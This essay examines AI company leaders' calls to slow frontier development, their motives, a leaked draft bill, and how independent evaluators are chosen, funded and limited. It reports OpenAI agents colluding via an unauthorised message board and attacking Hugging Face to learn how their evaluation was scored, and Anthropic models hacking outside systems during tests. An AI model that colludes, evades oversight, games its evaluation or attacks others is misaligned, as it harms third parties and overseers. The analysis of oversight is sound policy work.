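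Tyler Cowen, another economist, proposes in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that each of the leaders sincerely wants his own company to win. Amodei more or less explains why he would want this in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices, and that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. After the White House meeting, Anthropic said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place". Musk seems to fit Cowen's description too, since within weeks of setting up xAI he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

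The remaining possibility is that they believe what they say. Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company or a lead to protect, so his belief can't have begun with his interest in Anthropic. Many people below him share it. Two months before the essay, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. Many of them probably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. But they gave up little by signing, since they asked the American government to support the development of tools for slowing AI internationally and did not ask their employers to slow down.

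### What the companies did next

These explanations predict somewhat different behaviour, some of which was visible by December. Some of the evidence comes from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. He listed nine things Anthropic had done that fitted badly with its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's reply.

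| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | The leader asks for a general slowdown and trailing companies object | Trailing companies agreed, at little cost to themselves |
| Relief from spending | Companies buy less computing, or seek a deal that lets all of them buy less | Anthropic had signed computing deals worth $500 billion, though Amodei says they came before his essay |
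| A better sales pitch | A company stops chasing the most capable model, whatever its rivals do | Anthropic released a record-setting model on 9 November |
| Wanting one's own company to win | Leaders ask for limits on everyone and keep racing until the limits apply | Anthropic and OpenAI both did this |
| Belief in the danger | Leaders accept some cost to reduce the danger, at least where they think it will help | Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access, but neither announced that it would slow down alone |

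The endorsements from OpenAI and xAI count against the theory that Amodei was protecting a lead, because a freeze would keep both companies behind. But all of these companies were ahead of most other developers, and a freeze that also held back newcomers would protect the whole group. Endorsing a slowdown also commits a company to nothing until someone proposes a specific number.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress. The model scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record, held by OpenAI, was 169. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled roughly four months of progress. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newest model had roughly matched Anthropic's.

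The release is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. Anthropic must have done much of the work on the model before September, and a company can slow its training and still sell what it has finished. Someone who sincerely thought that only a common limit would help, and that he would lose influence by falling behind, would have released the model, as would someone who only wanted to win. The release therefore does little to help us choose between belief in the danger and Cowen's explanation, but it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had lost interest in having the most capable model.

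Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the sale. Going ahead with the sale is also weak evidence about his beliefs, since a worried company needs money as much as a careless one. The sale matters more for the future, because many more people would now lose money if Anthropic slowed down.

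The last two explanations in the table fit best, and they are compatible. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and also believe, perhaps with too little doubt, that he is the right person to build it. An observer can't determine from the events between September and December how much each belief mattered, because both led to the same behaviour.

### What a costly commitment would look like

A commitment would help distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one if the insincere company would refuse to make it, or would abandon it when it became expensive. Amodei says Anthropic has made many such commitments. In his reply to Calvin, he listed, among other things, strict filters against misuse of its models in biology, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a clash with the Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the gift of 5 percent of the company's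 stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and often criticises Anthropic, accepts that these decisions cost it a good deal, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The items on the list also differ in how much they cost. Turning away Chinese customers loses Anthropic revenue that could be estimated. Amodei's support for limits on chip exports to China, which he also counts, costs Anthropic much less and holds back its Chinese competitors.

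None of these is a promise to go slower. Anthropic once had something like one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Calvin, the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A rule written years earlier may turn out to be foolish, but if a company can rewrite a commitment when it becomes restrictive, outsiders shouldn't treat that commitment as much evidence of what the company will do.

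In November, a dispute about unilateral pauses covered what a stronger commitment would involve. The blogger Scott Alexander had written against what he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone joins, but he thinks one probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks, a company that had stopped alone would have given up its place at the front for nothing, and the world is safer if the most careful companies are still there.

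Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied on 3 November that nobody needs to stop forever. In the pause he describes, a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models and defines the pause to suit its teams. Its researchers move to safety and product work instead of losing their jobs. If other companies don't follow, the company resumes training.

This limits the loss and also lets outsiders learn about the company's motives. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $4 billion in lost customers if its rivals carried on, and nothing if they paused too. Suppose also that pausing would improve its reputation by $1 billion either way, and that it sees a 25 percent chance that its rivals will follow. On average, pausing would lose it $2 billion. A company that cares only about money won't pause, but one that also values the safety gained from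 a general pause at more than $8 billion will, because a 25 percent chance of that gain is worth more than $2 billion.

If the chance of being followed were 80 percent, the average loss would be only $0.8 billion, and both companies would pause. So outsiders learn most about a company's beliefs from a pause when rivals are unlikely to join it, which is also when the pause is least likely to achieve anything. A company that asks for a coordinated slowdown and waits for the others avoids this test. That may be the wiser policy, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe the company is sincere.

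Alexander's side can answer that a company should simply promise to pause if its rivals do. Irving doubts that this is as easy as it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies seldom do that. A company that pauses first must also interpret such evidence, but only when deciding whether to start again.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the fallback plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He sees no practical difference between a careful company that races to build powerful AI before the careless ones and a company that simply races. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said that if governments would not agree on a pause, his second choice was for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves.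 That is close to Amodei's second step, but Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to arrange a pause.

Amodei has ruled out a full stop, writing on 30 November that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first and its benefits are so large. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, disagrees. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would have the United States pause at once to show China that it was serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible only if the talks failed. His plan applies Irving's conditional pause to a country instead of a company.

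How much time is needed depends on how hard it is to make very capable AI reliable. Researchers still disagree about that, and nobody's motives can settle it. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, a slowdown by America alone might be long enough, but if Lifland is right, it would end before the work was done.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

While Amodei was publicly calling for slower progress, Anthropic was privately showing congressional offices a draft bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

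Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to tell the Commerce Department about any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

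As Hashim explains, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay. He warned that in six to twelve months, agents might be able to seize much of the internet. A court could easily decide that a danger six months away was not imminent, and by the time it became imminent, the model might already be in use. Amodei also wrote that the incident that alarmed him hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

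The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, although states could still have protected children. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed a new act of Congress. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. A bill that only Congress can update is badly suited to institutions that slow.

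Some of the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised the draft's rules on companies' security and its provisions for models that escape containment and for automated AI research. Still, he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prints much of a long reply from Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the company's June proposals would look like as a bill, and that the ideas in the pacing essay were too new to include. He said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came straight from California law, but agreed that they probably needed another look. He also said that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law that left the states entirely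 free. He argued that the power to block was large enough to need protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use that power.

The fear of abuse is reasonable. A government that disliked a company could call its models dangerous, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz also wants courts involved, but he would let the government act first and the developer challenge the order quickly, because blocking a safe model for a few weeks costs its developer revenue, while a dangerous model may do damage that no court can undo. Workplace safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, lets a judge order an employer to stop without hearing from the employer first.

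The company made some concessions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that it would rewrite part of the draft, and Cimino said the new text would give states a larger role. Amodei went further in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei also asks in the essay for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

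Critics could read the change as a sign that the draft was a clumsy opening offer to a Congress that seemed unlikely to accept more, or that Anthropic asked for what it wanted and backed down when people saw it. The next version Anthropic gives to legislators will be better evidence than either essay, particularly if it includes a numerical speed limit.

### An exemption from antitrust law

Amodei's second step could break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. For example, an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to train no larger model for six months could be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The proposed solution is an exemption that would let developers cooperate on safety.

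The case for it follows from the example of the two companies that each spend $50 billion. If neither can slow down alone, a law that forbids them to agree on a slowdown keeps both racing, even when both think the race is dangerous. Developers may also hesitate to warn one another about a flaw in a training method if their lawyers worry about how the conversation would look.

But the same example is also an argument against an exemption, because the two companies would want the agreement even if their models were harmless. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The companies had presented the programme as a way to share useful technology, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, their cooperation delayed the introduction of cleaner cars.

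A narrow exemption could avoid most of this. It could cover the exchange of information about dangerous behaviour, security and test results, and exclude prices, customers and wages. Agreements to limit training could require approval from an official who had seen the evidence, and lapse after a year unless the official renewed them. Publishing the agreements would let rivals and customers object.

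A speed limit set by law would not need an antitrust exemption, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule. A company that wanted only to reduce the danger should therefore accept either route. If a company insisted on a private agreement with secret terms, people would have more reason to suspect that it wanted to save money.

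### Evidence that does not depend on the speakers

The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than anything a chief executive has written about it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved and published its findings in August, before Amodei's essay. It found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation they were taking was scored.

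Readers don't have to trust Amodei to accept this account, though the independence of such evaluators is a separate question. Part of the event took place on Hugging Face's computers, so a company with different interests from OpenAI's could check it. OpenAI also had strong reason to play the incident down, but it called the break-in a "warning shot", which is a statement against its own interest and so fairly reliable.

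The findings show that agents this capable can coordinate against their developer's wishes and attack someone else's systems, but not how often this happens. The agents were taking a hacking test, and agents that answer customers' emails might never do anything similar. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its members for the group. METR found a less dramatic motive, which was to find out how they were being marked, but agents that break into a company for that reason would still be a serious problem in any workplace.

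Outsiders can also test some of the other claims. A comment published with the employees' statement cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in real software. If another team can run the same tests and get similar results, readers don't need to consider who employs the people citing those results.

The claim that AI is speeding up its own development depends much more on what the companies report. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it based the figure on ratings by its own models. If believed, the figure helps a company that is about to sell shares to investors or that wants legislators to support a slowdown. Epoch's index is a partial check, because it measures released models, but it can't show what caused them to improve or how good the unreleased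 ones are.

Amodei's forecast of an attack on the internet within six to twelve months also rests on his judgement, as does his estimate that a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the risk. The forecast deserves some weight because he knows more about these systems than most of his critics do, but neither essay gives a calculation that others could repeat.

The companies' accounts of their own accidents are the hardest of their claims to take on trust. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own. Yet Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A faulty set-up may well have been the cause. The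 logs of those incidents would show what the agents were trying to do, and an outside investigator could read them, as METR read OpenAI's.

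## Outside evaluators and who pays them

METR's investigators could describe what OpenAI's agents had done because they had read the logs. Most people will never read those logs, so they need to know whether an outside evaluator is free to report bad news. The best evidence on what gives evaluators that freedom comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors who no longer worked for the factory

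Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 factories. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

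Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59 percent. Even if every factory they failed was over the limit, 52 of every 93 they passed were too, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

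Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful where the factory wasn't paying them. The old system's problem therefore went beyond attracting dishonest people. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the re-checks.

The re-checks would be difficult to copy in AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit on how likely a model can be to deceive its developer, and no agreed way to measure that likelihood, so two honest evaluators could study the same model and disagree.

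### What the companies agreed to

The Gujarat results are a reason to ask who chooses an evaluator and who pays it. For AI, it also matters what the evaluator is allowed to see, who can stop it from publishing, and where its staff work next.

Anthropic put Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators into practice in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including the nonprofit research lab Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail.

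| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though Anthropic has supplied free use of its models | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What can its staff see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
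| Who can stop publication? | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and bars results on models it uses only internally |

Both companies chose their own evaluators, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. Neither company pays a fee in these two cases, which removes the most obvious pressure, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

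In September, Altman promised to give evaluators the same access as Anthropic, but OpenAI's terms are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from the promise.

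The most worrying term is the ban on publishing results about internal models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gains from demand for embedded evaluators, but its argument depends on when the incident happened, which Apollo's interest doesn't affect. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone senior will read them, but the public may not learn about a model's dangerous behaviour until OpenAI releases the model.

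A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it hard to report that, for example, a manager ignored a warning, unless the manager left a record. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

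Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR later found some transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

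### METR's verdict on Anthropic's claim of low risk

METR published its sharpest criticism of Anthropic before it had the new access. Anthropic had claimed in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

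They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassurance based on limited capability stops applying as models improve. Anthropic released a record-setting model less than three weeks after the review appeared, so readers can't assume the July verdict applies to it.

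Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method during Anthropic's check but changed no conclusions. So METR was willing to criticise its host in public, and Anthropic let it, which is good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes.

It is weaker evidence that a really damaging finding would come out, because METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. METR also agreed with the main conclusion in two other reviews, both about the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed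 a low risk but said it was plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic may have been right all three times. But until an evaluator tells a company that its central safety claim is false, nobody will know how the company would react.

### Most of the evidence blacked out

METR's largest study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On one benchmark index, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the data.

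Access to private documents clarified at least one of Anthropic's public claims. The company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than its staff thought it might be.

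Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is believable, and METR has sometimes judged such requests fair. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report and thought that publishing the passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much about risk.

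Liam Byrne, chair of Britain's House of Commons business committee, asked for the full November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Fear of helping competitors is a good reason to keep the redacted passages from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from legislators who agree to secrecy. The passages could still leak, but a supervised reading room could reduce that risk.

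### Can METR afford to offend Anthropic?

The writer SE Gyges objected to the arrangement within days of Amodei's essay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The last point is correct, since no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access. Ending the arrangement would embarrass the company, especially just after a critical report, which gives METR some protection. But a company could also reduce access gradually or let an agreement lapse, which would attract less attention. Publishing each request for access and the company's answer, as Transluce plans to do, would make such changes harder to hide.

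The shortage of staff is just as serious. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. If each read one transcript a minute for a full working year, together they would read about 720,000, or 0.15 percent of the 481 million that Anthropic searched. They have to rely on software to find the transcripts worth reading, and Anthropic's first search shows how easily software can miss an incident. More money would help, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over six months, but experienced people are harder to find.

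Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Disclosure didn't eliminate the bias in the coin-jar experiments, though it is better than silence. Choosing staff without close friends at the company would reduce bias more, but in such a small field it would rule out some of the best candidates.

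Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, argues on social media that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). He says that organisations funding METR depend on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that most of Good Ventures' portfolio is Anthropic stock, worth more than $7 billion.

Bass's figures are unconfirmed, and the conclusion goes too far even if they are right. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. That rule excludes the people with the most direct stake but, as stated, still allows donations from a foundation that owns shares in a developer, so Bass has identified a possible gap.

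It is unclear which way such a donor would push METR. A foundation with billions in Anthropic stock would lose money if METR found the company's models unsafe. But the same foundation may give to METR because it fears AI, and would then welcome an alarming report. Readers could judge these incentives better if evaluators published the large donations they receive along with the donors' holdings. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists each donation of $70,000 or more with its date, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It doesn't show what the donors own.

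Bass also complains that people in AI safety "just shuffle between organizations". Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write its October review, used to work at OpenAI. Experience like that helps an evaluator know where to look. Hoping for a future job at the company is more of a problem, because it gives an evaluator a reason to go easy on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally bars inspectors from working for a company for some time after they inspect it.

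A company can also hire an entire evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, its fourth assessor, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like a contract. Goodfire's work could still make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

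Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the same doubt. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers believe AI is safe. Accounting firms once had a similar conflict. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work, and Andersen missed or tolerated a huge fraud. Congress then banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

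### Examiners a company cannot send away

Government institutes avoid the problem of donors because taxpayers fund them. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models, and the British institute has published an incident report on how one of Anthropic's models behaved during its tests. But the institutes mostly depend on companies agreeing to give them access. They also answer to governments that want AI investment, so public funding doesn't make them disinterested.

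Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses.

Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators with the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. The two groups do similar work, but Gyges is right that METR has nothing like the examiners' authority. A bank can't choose its examiner, refuse to hand over its records or end the visit. Banks pay for national supervision through fees that depend largely on their size, so a harsh report doesn't reduce the regulator's income. A senior examiner who leaves the agency generally has to wait a year before working for the bank.

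METR's terms are better in one respect, because bank examiners' findings are confidential and the public usually learns about them only after a bank fails, if at all. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. If depositors had read those findings, they might have pushed harder for fixes, but they might also have started the run sooner.

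A law for AI could combine the examiners' guaranteed access, METR's right to publish, and the funding model used in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a pool, and a public agency would assign evaluators and send a second team to re-check some of their work. If five companies each spent $50 billion a year on training, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $250 million a year. If a falsely flattering report could win an evaluator $1 million in future business, and the second team re-checked one report in five, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to make such reports unprofitable.

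Licensing auditors would not be enough if developers still picked and paid them, since official certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors could have the same problem. The SAFE AI Act would avoid it by using government evaluators, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand the models.

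Random assignment also requires several evaluators who could do the same job, and AI has few. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Until there are more evaluators, an agency could assign a lead evaluator and add a member chosen by a rival developer or a critic. The National Academy's telephone panel similarly included engineers from AT&T and from companies that wanted to connect to AT&T's network. Anthropic would probably object to a competitor seeing its training methods, so the critic's choice would be easier to admit.

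## Steps for judging a safety argument from an interested party

Legislators, journalists and voters often have to judge a safety argument before any outside evaluator has examined it, or after a company has redacted most of the evaluator's evidence. They can learn from the seven cases, because in most of them people eventually found out who was right about at least part of the dispute.

| Case | Who spoke | Gained from | Did the claim about the hazard hold up? | Did the remedy fit? | What settled it |
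|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine | Dairy farmers | Delay | No on health, yes on fraud | No, the tax hit honest sales too | Scientists' testimony on health |
| Telephone attachments | AT&T | Delay | Yes, for badly made equipment | No, the ban covered harmless devices | A mixed panel of engineers, then decades of registered equipment |
| Leaded gasoline | Ethyl and its owners | Speed | No, exhaust was not safe | No, the public breathed lead while waiting for proof | Independent studies of the environment, teeth and blood |
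| CFCs | DuPont | Speed, later a ban | Its doubts were wrong and its later warning was right | Mostly, though DuPont wanted a slow phase-out | Measurements over Antarctica |
| Robotaxis | Drivers' unions and Waymo | Delay (unions), speed (Waymo) | Waymo's did on injuries, but not yet on deaths or snow | A monitor in every car fits poorly | Crash reports, for Waymo only |
| AI laws | AI developers | Usually lighter rules | Unsettled | Some amendments were sensible and others weakened the law | Nothing yet |
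| Call to slow down | Heads of AI companies | Possibly both | Agents did attack another company, but the forecast is untested | Nobody has proposed a specific limit | METR's reading of the logs, for the attack only |

A reader could not have worked out who was right from what each party stood to gain. The dairy farmers and AT&T both gained from delay, but the farmers were wrong about digestion and tapeworms, while AT&T was right about dangerous voltages. Ethyl and Waymo both gained from avoiding delay, but Ethyl was wrong about its exhaust, while Waymo has good evidence for its claim about injuries. DuPont was wrong about ozone while it profited from CFCs, and right once it expected to profit from their replacements.

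The seven cases suggest that a party's interest is a better guide to the remedy it will propose than to whether it is telling the truth. The dairy industry wanted a heavy tax on the margarine that looked most like butter, AT&T wanted a box that only its rivals' customers had to pay for, and the drivers' unions wanted a paid person in every driverless car. All three remedies would have helped the people who proposed them even if the hazard had been tiny. Seven cases chosen for their variety can't show how often interested parties tell the truth.

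### The nine steps

Each step would have helped readers in one of the cases and misled them in another. When the steps lead to different conclusions, a direct check of the hazard should count for more than anything inferred from the speaker's behaviour.

1. Restate the argument without the speaker. AT&T's warning about mains voltage on telephone lines would be just as true if a rival had made it. The step works badly when the speaker's knowledge is most of the evidence. Without Amodei's name, his forecast that AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year is only a guess with a date attached. A reader would then give it less weight than it deserves.

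2. Separate the hazard claim from the remedy claim. DuPont was right in 1988 that CFCs were destroying ozone, but that didn't show that the world needed HCFCs for decades. With robotaxis, judging the hazard alone could lead a reader to support a bad rule. Waymo's cars do hurt people, but human drivers would have had many more injury crashes over the same distance. The hazard has to be compared with whatever would replace it.

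3. Find the premises that outsiders can check. After the 1987 measurements over Antarctica, nobody had to rely on DuPont's word about ozone. The easiest premise to check may not be the important one, though. The CFC manufacturers were right in 1981 that ozone had not measurably declined, but it was too early for a decline to show. Before checking a premise, a reader should ask what the check would show if the claim were false.

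4. Ask what evidence the speaker would have withheld. Cruise told regulators about its 2023 crash but not that the car had dragged the victim. An official who had asked what Cruise would least like to show would have insisted on watching the whole video. In the case of leaded gasoline, this question could have sent a reader looking for hidden files when the bigger problem was that Kehoe's laboratory had never done the most important studies.

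5. See whether the remedy's thresholds and exemptions follow the hazard or the speaker's market. The 1902 margarine tax was forty times higher on yellow margarine than on white, even if the seller had labelled it honestly. Colour mattered to fraud, but it mattered more to competition with butter. The same test could make California's SB 53 look worse than it is. Its revenue threshold tracks danger poorly, but it spares the large companies' smaller rivals, so it is hardly a favour to the large ones.

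6. Look for a narrower remedy. Registering telephone equipment protected the network without banning harmless devices, and AT&T had no good engineering reason to reject it. A narrower remedy can also be too narrow. The American phase-out of CFC aerosols left other uses alone, and CFC production was growing again by 1986.

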